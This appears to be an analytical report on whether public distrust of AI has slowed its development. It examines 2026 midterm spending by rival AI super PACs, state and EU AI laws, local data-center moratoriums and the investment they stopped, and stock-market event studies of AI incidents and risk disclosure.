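The AI industry funded both sides of the argument over AI regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's super PAC, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

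NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The best-known contest between the two networks was a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him.

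A defeat like that could still frighten other legislators, but the winning side also lost donor support. After the race, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation because OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports, and another major donor later distanced himself from the group. The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida after endorsing state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

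Both networks spent mostly on primaries. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis reported in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The Intercept thinks they pulled back when they saw how the public felt. That explanation fits Public First less well than Leading the Future, since Public First shares the public's unease and had no obvious reason to hide from it. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports Leading the Future's own explanation, that money goes further in primaries because voters know less about the candidates.

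Election results may also be a poor measure of the money's effect. A group that wants to prevent a federal law can succeed without a majority if it has enough allies to weaken a bill or hold it up in one chamber. It is not yet clear how many allies the spending gained in the new Congress.

### Which laws limit speed

The laws and ballot measures that have passed differ in whether they could slow AI at all.

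| Measure | What it does | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require safety documents and incident reports | No. Developers do not need the state's permission to train or release a model |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Require documentation and, for the most powerful models, incident reports | Only indirectly, if preparing documents delays a release |
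| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Ban uses such as manipulative AI and the mass collection of facial images from the internet | No. They restrict what people may do with AI |
| Local ballot measures of November 2026 | Ban, pause or restrict data centers | Yes, for construction in those communities |

Reporting laws could slow developers indirectly if a bad report led to lawsuits or public anger, but the AIMS survey asked about a different kind of slowdown. Both American state laws predate most of the 2026 polls, so the polls cannot show that public pressure produced the laws.

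President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, the Associated Press reports. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and companies have given him voluntary promises in place of a law. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he handles the issue. That disapproval may have helped Democrats win the House, but they still cannot pass a law on their own. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

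The 60-vote requirement also protects the state laws, because a bill to replace them with a single federal rule would need 60 votes too. Leading the Future favors such a rule, and whether Congress should adopt one is among the main disputes between the industry's supporters and opponents. If Congress is deadlocked, states will probably continue to pass their own rules while it does little.

House committees can still summon executives and demand documents without the Senate or the president, and several Democrats promised after the election to use those powers against technology companies. That would increase public scrutiny of developers before any law changed. Representative Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, has promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency and technical standards. Even the industry's critics, then, focus much of their agenda on disclosure and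 product rules, which might not change the pace of development.

### A late constraint or a weak one

Some people think public opinion does constrain AI development but has been slow to take effect. Politicians' recent behavior supports this view. In August, *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) described candidates catching up with their voters. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year pause in data-center construction. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor and his Republican challenger each ran advertisements blaming the other for data centers. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than the industry's spending. If he is right, laws should follow in 2027 or later, so their absence in 2026 would not show that public opinion has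 no effect.

Two arguments suggest that public opinion matters little. The stronger one is that AI ranks too low among voters' concerns. A politician who knows that voters dislike AI, but that few will decide their vote by it, can satisfy them with a minor measure. The other is that the industry is too well organized and funded. The election results weaken this argument, because the industry was divided and its preferred candidates often lost close races.

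According to Alexander, opponents of data centers in a July Fox News poll most often cited energy and water, and far fewer cited dislike of AI itself. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, responded to such complaints with rules meant to protect the electric grid, conserve water and keep costs off household bills. A company that pays for its own power and water can comply with rules like these and keep training larger models. If such rules satisfy voters, public opinion will have changed who pays for AI's power and water without slowing AI development much.

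The evidence so far suggests that public distrust has led to real restrictions, but mostly on data center construction. Voters approved nearly all of the roughly 40 local measures against data centers on the November ballot. Neither Congress nor any of the state laws above has limited how capable a model may become or how quickly. Whether public distrust has slowed AI at all therefore depends largely on whether the local measures reduce the supply of computing power.

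## Has local opposition slowed the building of data centers?

A developer can train a model without asking the public, but a data center needs land, water and electricity. Local governments control zoning, approve site plans, and in some places supply the water, so residents can stop a project through their local council even though the council has no authority over AI itself.

Councils usually delay data centers with a moratorium, a temporary pause that gives officials time to write permanent rules. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a utility authority that imposed one on water and sewer service to data centers, at the unanimous request of the municipalities that govern it. According to the article, a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it would exclude a legal use of land, although state laws differ. Judges can also overturn a pause adopted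 without proper notice, or a permit denial based only on neighbors' unsupported complaints. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after a lawsuit, and other Texas counties then abandoned similar plans, according to GatherGov, a company that searches local government meeting records.

### What residents object to

Opposition grew quickly in 2026. The share of adult citizens who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in one that ended in July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). An August poll by Embold Research and Heatmap Pro found that 75% of respondents opposed one near their home. A year earlier, Americans had been roughly split, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

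Other pollsters' figures do not all fall between these. A Gallup poll in May found that 71% opposed a data center in their area, according to Pluribus News, and Gallup (2026) reports that nearly half were strongly opposed. The lower July figure, 61%, came from a pollster that asked a different question, so it probably does not show that opposition fell. A Politico poll about data centers within three miles of home found much less opposition, 53% among Kamala Harris voters and 33% among Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The rise within each pollster's own series is better evidence that opposition has grown.

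Researchers disagree about which local harm matters most. Mike Greenfield, Embold's chief executive, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs". *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, instead emphasizes how people expect a data center to affect life in their community. Egan compares the 2025 protests with earlier fights over fracking, wind farms and transmission lines, in which people also worried about land, water, noise and bills.

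Annenberg's results are the best evidence that fear of AI did not cause the recent rise in opposition. Opposition to local data centers grew by 12 points in four months, while the share of people who said the government does too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If people had become more afraid of AI in that time, more of them would probably have wanted regulation.

Distrust of AI could still have made people more willing to object. In August, six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania did not want the United States to build any data centers for AI, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). The question did not mention their own neighborhood, so worries about noise and views cannot fully explain the answers. Eight in ten of the youngest voters were opposed, and young adults were also the most likely to call AI bad for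 society in October's ABC/Post/Ipsos poll.

A company can answer complaints about electricity bills by paying for its own power, but it has less to offer residents who don't want AI to exist.

### What the restrictions cover

Local restrictions on data centers multiplied within months. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted over 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, most of them from 2026. By October 7, close to 500 towns, cities and counties had restrictions, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The totals depend on the counting method, however. In September, Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, had already found 632 jurisdictions in GatherGov's meeting records, whereas a Bipartisan Policy Center report in July identified only 54, according to the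 law firm Duane Morris (2026). By November, North Carolina alone had 57, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026).

Counting places also gives a permanent ban and a 45-day pause equal weight, although the terms of individual measures differ widely (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026; OUT FRONT Magazine, *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*, 2026; KVCR News, *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development*, 2026).

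| Place | What officials stopped | For how long | What can still proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Discretionary state environmental permits | Up to a year from July 14, 2026 | Projects with applications already deemed complete |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | Permits for sites that use at least 25 megawatts (MW) | 18 months | Smaller sites |
| Aurora, Colorado | Review of new applications in much of the city | Until September 30, 2027, or new rules | Earlier applications; land farther east |
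| Mooresville, North Carolina | New applications | 12 months | Earlier applications |
| Moreno Valley, California | All approvals | 45 days, with an extension likely | No new approvals, and the council may make the ban permanent |

Most of these measures exempt applications filed before they take effect, which gives developers a reason to file quickly. Microsoft applied to build a data center in Aurora hours before the pause there took effect. On the evening of the vote, the mayor had announced that Vantage was abandoning a 500 MW project that would have been the largest announced in Colorado. Within days of defeating that project, residents learned of Microsoft's.

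Texas also has a statewide moratorium, according to Random Lengths News, but it did not stop all building. In October the developer Crusoe began constructing a 450 MW building for Microsoft in Abilene, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Cleanview, which sells data on energy and data-center projects, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 41% of the country's planned data-center capacity, but most of the promised pauses would affect only projects that have not started construction.

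### How much investment opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on local opposition, publishes the longest-running totals. Its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covered two years and counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. The firm's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* counted at least $156 billion blocked or delayed in 2025 alone. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted almost as much in three months, with 75 projects worth about $130 billion. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

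The next quarter's total fell by about half, to $68 billion (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). According to the polls, opposition was not weakening. The totals vary widely because a few very large projects can make up most of a quarter's total.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae found 16 projects stopped by local opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, while Heatmap Pro, another tracker, gave an estimate of about $130 billion for the same quarter. Heatmap Pro considers its own figures too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their expected cost.

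| Period | Tracker | Projects affected | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | At least $156 billion | Blocked and delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | About $130 billion | Blocked and delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | $68 billion | Uko describes all of it as blocked |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | $64 billion | Stopped |
| January–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | At least $260 billion | Canceled |

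Data Center Watch's totals combine delayed and blocked projects, which should not count the same. Blocked projects made up only 28% of the value in its first report. If the same share applied to its $198 billion total for the first half of 2026, about $56 billion in projects would have been blocked. A project could also be counted twice if residents delayed it in one quarter and defeated it in the next.

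### Why these totals overstate the loss

Heatmap Pro's figure of $260 billion in canceled investment is the announced value of the projects, which covers several years of spending. If developers would have spent it evenly over four years, the loss is $65 billion a year. By comparison, the four largest data-center operators plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026.

Many announced projects would also have failed without any protest. Developers had announced 241 gigawatts (GW) of American data centers by the end of 2025, but only a third of that was under active development, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis described by the American Public Power Association (2026). If only a third of the canceled projects would otherwise have been built, and companies move half of that investment to other sites, the net loss would be about a sixth of the canceled investment.

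| Step | Investment lost | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro's total for nine months | $260 billion | 36% |
| Spread over four years | $65 billion a year | 9% |
| Count only the third that would have been built | $22 billion a year | 3% |
| Subtract the half that moves elsewhere | $11 billion a year | 1.5% |

The four years and the half are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them. The third may be too low, because residents are more likely to fight a project that looks as if it will happen. If communities stopped the same amount every year, the losses from four sets of projects would overlap by the fourth year, and the final figure would be 6% instead of 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because the four companies' spending is worldwide and the canceled projects include those of other American developers.

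Comparing canceled projects with those that developers have started is fairer because both are valued at their full cost. Cleanview estimates that the data centers developers began constructing in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. That is almost four times the cost of the projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled.

### What satellite images show

Cleanview's analysts examine satellite images each month and record when a building's foundation and steel appear, so their data exclude projects that were announced but never started. Developers started 96 buildings with 11.7 GW of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, the most capacity on record, and 65 buildings with 8.4 GW in the third.

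The 28% drop came as local restrictions were spreading, but the timing is weak evidence that they caused it. Developers still started 55% more capacity in the third quarter than in the same quarter of 2025. In October they started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's total, and if work on them had begun a month earlier, the third-quarter drop would have been 14% instead of 28%.

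October's figures may also overstate how much construction will follow. Developers who expected new governors to impose pauses had a reason to start before the governors took office. Some of the work begun that month could therefore have otherwise started later, though Cleanview's data cannot show whether this happened.

### Power shortages and other causes of delay

Many data centers were running late before most of the local restrictions existed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be delayed. Sightline named power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as causes. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites a similar estimate from another firm, Currence, and names electricity and local resistance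 as big reasons. Neither estimate separates the delay caused by electricity problems from the delay caused by opposition.

Limited access to electricity is a more likely cause of the early part of the slowdown than local opposition. Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW of new projects to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Its analyst attributed the drop to the queue for grid connections. Most local bans came later, so they cannot have caused that decline, although earlier protests could have contributed.

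Equipment shortages could explain long delays even in towns that welcome data centers. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* reports a wait of 128 to 144 weeks for a large transformer, as well as shortages of switchgear and construction workers. Introl sells services to the industry, so its figures deserve some caution. A chip shortage would be less likely to delay the foundations that Cleanview counts, because companies install chips later.

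The effect of opposition is clearest when a local government formally rejects a project, as happened with 11 of Relae's 16 projects. Its role in the five withdrawals is less certain, because a developer that withdraws after an angry meeting may also have lost its power supply or its customer. Even a formal rejection shows only that the project failed at that site, not that it would otherwise have been built, since the developer might have run out of money or power later.

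### Concessions and secrecy

Some companies try to win over residents with money or land. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 200 data-center buildings, and Amazon planned four more on a former university campus it bought there for $427 million. After residents objected, Amazon agreed never to build data centers on the site, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post. Amazon also promised the county 25 acres, worth about $65 million, and $5 million for housing.

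The next day, President Trump urged developers to pay residents a "dividend" for accepting data centers. Payments of this size would add little to the cost of a project worth billions, so opposition that ends in such a deal should hardly slow construction. In Loudoun, however, the county received the money and the land, and Amazon did not get its data center. Taxes on data centers already supplied about 39% of the county's budget, and the prospect of more revenue evidently was not enough to overcome the opposition.

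Secrecy can turn a dispute about land into one about trust. Relae lists transparency to communities, or the lack of it, among the three main trends in its data. Protect Oxmoor, an Alabama group that campaigns against data centers, says that a planned campus in Prince William County, Virginia, "died over the public's right to know", according to FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*. An Aurora resident asked for a plain summary of Microsoft's plans, including whether the building was the first of several.

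More information might not make residents more supportive of data centers, though. In a January survey of 8,512 adults, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* (2026). Information may not have caused the opposition, because people who live near a proposed site hear more about data centers and also have more reason to worry. But Pew's numbers don't support the idea that openness wins approval, and a company that stays secret risks complaints about its secrecy as well as about the data center.

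### What opposition does to financing

There is little evidence that local opposition makes data centers harder to finance. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) says that developers waiting for permits face "mounting financing pressure" and that their hardware may lose value while it sits idle. It also says that money is concentrating in the largest companies and in developers that can supply their own power. ABI sells research on these risks, and its announcement does not name a lender that refused a loan or charged more because of residents' opposition.

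Freedom Bunker reports that the investment firm Blackstone sold its stake in three Northern Virginia data centers during local protests, less than three years after investing. But investors sell buildings for many reasons, and the protests did not deter the buyer.

Opposition may raise the value of sites that already have permits. Data from the property firm *CBRE* show that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction (Vincent, 2026). In the third quarter, customers worldwide leased a record 18 GW, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). When space is this scarce, a developer with an approved site can charge more, while one still waiting for permission must keep paying for land that earns nothing. Large companies can bear that cost more easily than small ones, so opposition could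 give them a larger share of construction even if the number of data centers built stays the same.

### How much computing power was lost, delayed or moved

Some of the canceled capacity will probably reappear elsewhere. ABI expects large training centers to move to federal land, to remote sites with their own power, and to Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. Vincent reports that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia in construction, which is consistent with developers moving away from opposition, although Virginia's limited power could also explain the shift. Developers can sometimes avoid a ban without leaving the city. Aurora, for example, left its undeveloped land to the east open to data centers.

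Frontier AI developers, at least, were still getting new sites in late 2026. The three large buildings started in October were for Anthropic in West Virginia, Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan, and Microsoft in Texas. Together they will use about 1.6 GW, roughly three times what the abandoned project in Aurora would have used.

The satellite data give a rough upper limit on the delay so far. Construction starts fell by 3.3 GW between the second and third quarters. Even if opposition caused the entire drop, it would amount to less than 6% of the 58 GW under construction, and October's surge may have made up for part of it. The limit could be too low if, without opposition, developers would have started more in the third quarter than in the second.

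Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so most of those canceled before construction in 2026 would not have opened before late 2027 or 2028. Opposition has therefore had little chance to reduce the computing power used for the models released so far.

The larger risk to supply is in projects that have not started construction. ABI expects the 70 GW it counts as under construction to go ahead largely as planned, but considers another 276 GW at risk and predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. If the nine governors keep or impose their pauses and extend them for years, companies would have to find other places for about two-fifths of the capacity they plan to build in the United States. They could probably move some of it, but the new sites would also need power and neighbors willing to accept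 them.

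## Do stock markets punish AI harms and reward disclosure?

Investors can influence AI companies, though less directly than residents who stop a data center through their local council. They can sell their shares when a system causes harm, or demand a higher return before providing more money. If they consistently did either, harmful AI would be more expensive to develop, even without new laws.

### How to measure the cost of an incident

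An event study starts from how a share usually moves. Suppose that over the past year a company's shares rose or fell by 1.5% whenever an index of its industry rose or fell by 1%. One day, newspapers report that the company's chatbot gave customers dangerous medical advice. The index falls 1% that day, and the company's shares fall 4%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.5 × −1% | −1.5% |
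| Actual return | – | −4% |
| Abnormal return | −4% − (−1.5%) | −2.5% |

If the company was worth $200 billion, the abnormal return amounts to a loss of $5 billion.

But shares also move for no visible reason. If this company's abnormal returns typically vary by about 2 percentage points a day, a fall of 2.5 points or more would happen by chance on roughly one day in ten. Researchers therefore average many incidents. With 100 unrelated incidents, the typical error in the average drops from 2 points to 0.2, so an average of −2.5% is very unlikely to be chance. They also add up abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to understand it. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also more unrelated news.

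### What incidents have cost listed companies

Some AI failures should cost a company more than others. Customers may stop paying for a product that gives wrong answers, whereas the people harmed by a biased system are often not its customers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered most system failures but fewer than half of discrimination incidents, which would make sense if system failures cost companies more. A company's size should matter too, since the same lawsuit takes a larger share of a small company's profits.

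*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that real AI incidents led to an average abnormal loss of 21.04% at five American financial companies. With so few companies, one large loss can dominate the average. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average would also be 21%. The paper reports that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary market movement. It also finds a higher risk of bankruptcy at companies with AI incidents, but companies that are already struggling may be more likely to have incidents.

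The result suggests that investors sometimes punish AI failures, but it doesn't reliably show how large the penalty would be for a large technology company. Allmendinger and colleagues have assembled enough incidents for a much broader test, but leave the link to share prices for future research.

### When a risk makes capital more expensive

A share price can fall after an incident because investors expect fines and lost customers. It can also fall because they demand a higher risk premium, which is the extra return investors require for holding a risky asset. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $105 in a year. If they require a return of 5%, they will pay $100 for it today. If they come to see it as riskier and require 7%, they will pay only about $98, even though they still expect it to be worth $105. The company then raises less money from each share it sells.

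In standard finance theory, investors should not demand an extra return for the risk of a harm confined to one company. An investor who spreads money equally over 100 companies loses only 0.2% when one of them falls by 20%. Such harms happen to different companies at different times, so the investor can predict the average loss fairly well and subtract it from what the shares are worth. Investors need an extra return only for risks that hit many companies at once, such as a new law, because spreading money over more companies does not remove those risks.

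Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, dispute this for rare disasters. In their model, a company's chance of a serious AI incident is

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

where p₀ is the chance without any AI, z is how much AI the company uses, s is how well it manages social risks such as data privacy, and η sets the strength of the effect. Both z and s run from 0 to 1. With p₀ at 1% and η at 8%, a company that uses AI as heavily as possible has a 9% chance of an incident if its management is as bad as possible, 3% if it is middling and 1% if it is excellent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fixing very poor management. A company that hardly uses AI (z = 0.1) faces a risk of at most 1.8%.

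Badly managed companies also lose more when an incident happens. Ceccarelli and Wang assume that investors especially dislike rare, large losses and demand compensation for them even when the losses affect only one company. This assumption is the model's weak point, because an investor with shares in hundreds of companies would barely notice a disaster at one of them. It is more plausible for investors who hold shares in only a few companies, or if many AI incidents happen around the same time.

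To test the model, Ceccarelli and Wang looked at American companies around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which made both the promise and the dangers of generative AI more obvious to investors. They measured risk management with ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance practices. Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the lowest scores had abnormal returns of −2.9%, and the fifth with the highest scores gained about 1%. The difference came mainly from companies with more exposure to AI and from the social part of the score, particularly data privacy and security.

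Two further results suggest that investors were reacting to the risk of a disaster. Options that pay out if a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for companies with poor scores, while analysts' changes to their profit forecasts did not differ between the two groups. A similar gap in returns also appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and news reports pointed to disagreements over safety. But that event could also have made OpenAI's customers worry about losing a supplier, which is a commercial risk rather than a social one.

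Returns over the next two years fit the theory less well. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a strategy of buying those with low ESG scores and betting against those with high scores returned around 55% from January 2023 to December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for bearing the risk. But 55% is about 24% a year, which is a very large reward for a risk that had lowered prices by 4 points. Some of these companies may simply have done better than investors expected.

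### The one kind of risk news that appears to carry a premium

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) is the broadest test of whether AI risks carry a premium, and it uses news rather than individual incidents. Shen searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one AI term and one risk term. These articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's coverage in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

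A statistical program sorted the articles into 18 topics by which words tended to appear together. Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic and dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk. Software then compared the vocabulary of the remaining 14 with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which divides AI risks into seven domains. Only four domains matched any topic. For each of these, Shen built a daily measure of news coverage, called a factor, and isolated its unexpected changes.

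At the end of every month, Shen used each company's daily returns over the previous three months to estimate its exposure to each factor, meaning how much its shares moved with that factor. Shen then ranked the companies by exposure and split them into five groups. If a risk carries a premium, the most and least exposed groups should earn different returns the following month, even after accounting for known influences such as company size. The part of the return that those influences cannot explain is called alpha.

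The group of companies most exposed to misinformation news earned an alpha 0.49–0.57% a month higher than the least exposed group, or roughly 6–7% a year. Shen repeated the calculation in 75 variations for each factor and ran 30 regressions estimating how returns varied with exposure across about 3,700 companies.

| Factor | News behind its peaks | Significant alphas (of 75) | Significant regression estimates (of 30) |
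|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | Cambridge Analytica, data breaches, AI-assisted phishing | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | EU AI Act, White House executive order, Bletchley Declaration | 24 | 30 |
| Malicious use | Autonomous weapons, surveillance, drone warfare | 5 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Automation, job losses, data centers' use of power and water | 0 | 0 |

The regressions strongly support a premium on misinformation news, and the premium also appears in the years before ChatGPT. The portfolio results are weaker. Before adjustment for known influences, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance. Of the 24 significant alphas (the returns left after that adjustment), 14 were significant only at the 10% level, which about 10% of tests would pass by luck if there were no real effect.

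The differences in exposure also shrank quickly. Shen ranked companies by how closely their shares had moved with misinformation news over three months. In the following month, the groups stayed in the same order, but the gap between the top and bottom groups was only about 5% of its original size. It is hard to see why investors would demand 6% a year for a difference that mostly disappears within weeks.

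The factor's name is also misleading. The factor rests on a single topic, which covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. The software assigned only 36% of that topic to misinformation and the rest to malicious use and socioeconomic harm. The factor peaked when the EU developed and passed its AI Act, when the White House issued its executive order, and when technology companies made voluntary safety promises.

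Shen therefore suggests that the factor measures regulatory clarity. On this reading, a surge in coverage means that companies are learning what the rules will be, which is especially good for those investing heavily. Their shares would do well when the rules become clearer and badly when uncertainty grows, so investors would demand a higher return for holding them. In support, Shen found that the companies most exposed to the factor tended to be expanding their assets faster. But the factor measures the amount of coverage, not whether it describes clearer rules or a new dispute, and Shen proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

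Shen's analysis produced no factor for AI system safety, the domain that includes loss of control and other severe system failures. The Journal did publish articles on the subject, including one on a leading researcher's fear of human extinction, but the software gave the domain no weight in any topic. Shen therefore never tested whether investors demand a premium for the risk behind the gravest warnings about AI, and the missing factor is not evidence that they ignore it.

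### Regulation as bad news

Kris Shen's *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025), which is unrelated to the other Shen study, examined one of the same policy events and found a less favorable result. Shen measured companies' exposure to AI by how often managers and analysts used AI vocabulary on conference calls. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the most exposed companies did 1.84% worse than the least exposed. Excluding large companies shrank the gap. After the release of ChatGPT, by contrast, the most exposed companies had done 1.49% better.

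The stocks of companies that talk a lot about AI fell after the executive order, which suggests that investors did not see it mainly as welcome clarity. Both results can still be right, because a rule can reduce uncertainty while raising costs, and the companies whose stocks move with policy news are not necessarily the ones that discuss AI most. But the fall after the order is a reason not to assume that more policy news is good for AI companies.

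Both studies suggest that investors care about policy risk. Public distrust has so far produced few laws that limit AI development, but it could still affect share prices. If investors think public anger will lead to costly rules, they can push down the price of AI shares years before any law passes, though they may ignore polls showing distrust if they expect Congress to remain deadlocked.

### Do investors reward disclosure?

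Share prices fall less after an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk, according to Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. Disclosure may only change when shareholders take the loss, in which case the smaller fall is not a reward for openness.

Suppose a share would be worth $100 without any AI risk, and there is a 10% chance of an incident that costs $10 per share. If the company warns investors, they subtract the expected loss of $1 and pay $99. If the incident then happens, the price falls by $9 to $90. If investors don't know about the risk, the price falls by $10, from $100 to $90. The warning makes the fall smaller, but the share is worth $90 either way. Disclosure would bring a real benefit if it lowered the chance or cost of an incident, or if it made investors trust the company's other statements. Those benefits could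 also explain a smaller fall in the share price.

Investors also learn less from a warning when every company gives it. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures quoted by Allmendinger and colleagues. Warnings about cyber risks became less informative as they spread. Companies that gave them used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the link weakened.

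There is better evidence that investors reward companies for describing how they will use AI. Basnet, Elias and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, read the business descriptions that about 3,000 American companies filed from 2005 to 2018. They classified about 60% of the mentions of AI as concrete plans to use it, and the rest as vague or irrelevant. Companies that introduced concrete plans rose in value relative to their assets. Vague mentions had no effect, and companies that stayed silent while their competitors announced concrete plans lost value.

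Basnet and colleagues interpret this as causal because they compared each company before and after it first disclosed a plan to use AI and saw no earlier trend that would explain the rise. But investors were probably rewarding the plan itself, which they learned of through the filing. The result does not suggest that they would reward a company for admitting that its AI is dangerous.

The share of American public companies that voluntarily disclosed AI activity rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023, according to *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova of work by Cao, Liu, Qiu and Zhao. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reports that these companies later had faster growth in sales, hiring and investment, but also more volatile share prices. The volatility may come from the AI projects rather than from the disclosure.

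The law may give companies a stronger reason to disclose risks than the market does. A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle an SEC case about its statements on the misuse of user data. Shareholders can also sue when a hidden problem becomes public and the share price falls, and event studies help estimate the damages. In 2025, AI cases made up more than 40% of the "Current Trend" category in Stanford's database of securities class actions, according to *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026). That category covers only some of the lawsuits in the database, so AI's share of the total is lower.

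Disclosing safety information to investors has changed companies' behavior in at least one other industry. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to a study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Allmendinger and colleagues found no comparable effect for AI. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its self-driving vehicles after an accident in 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition after a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

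### Why the results may not apply to frontier developers

Almost none of this evidence concerns the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the periods these studies cover, so they had no daily share price to measure. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies because they wanted to study businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. They studied the removal of OpenAI's chief executive only through other companies' share prices.

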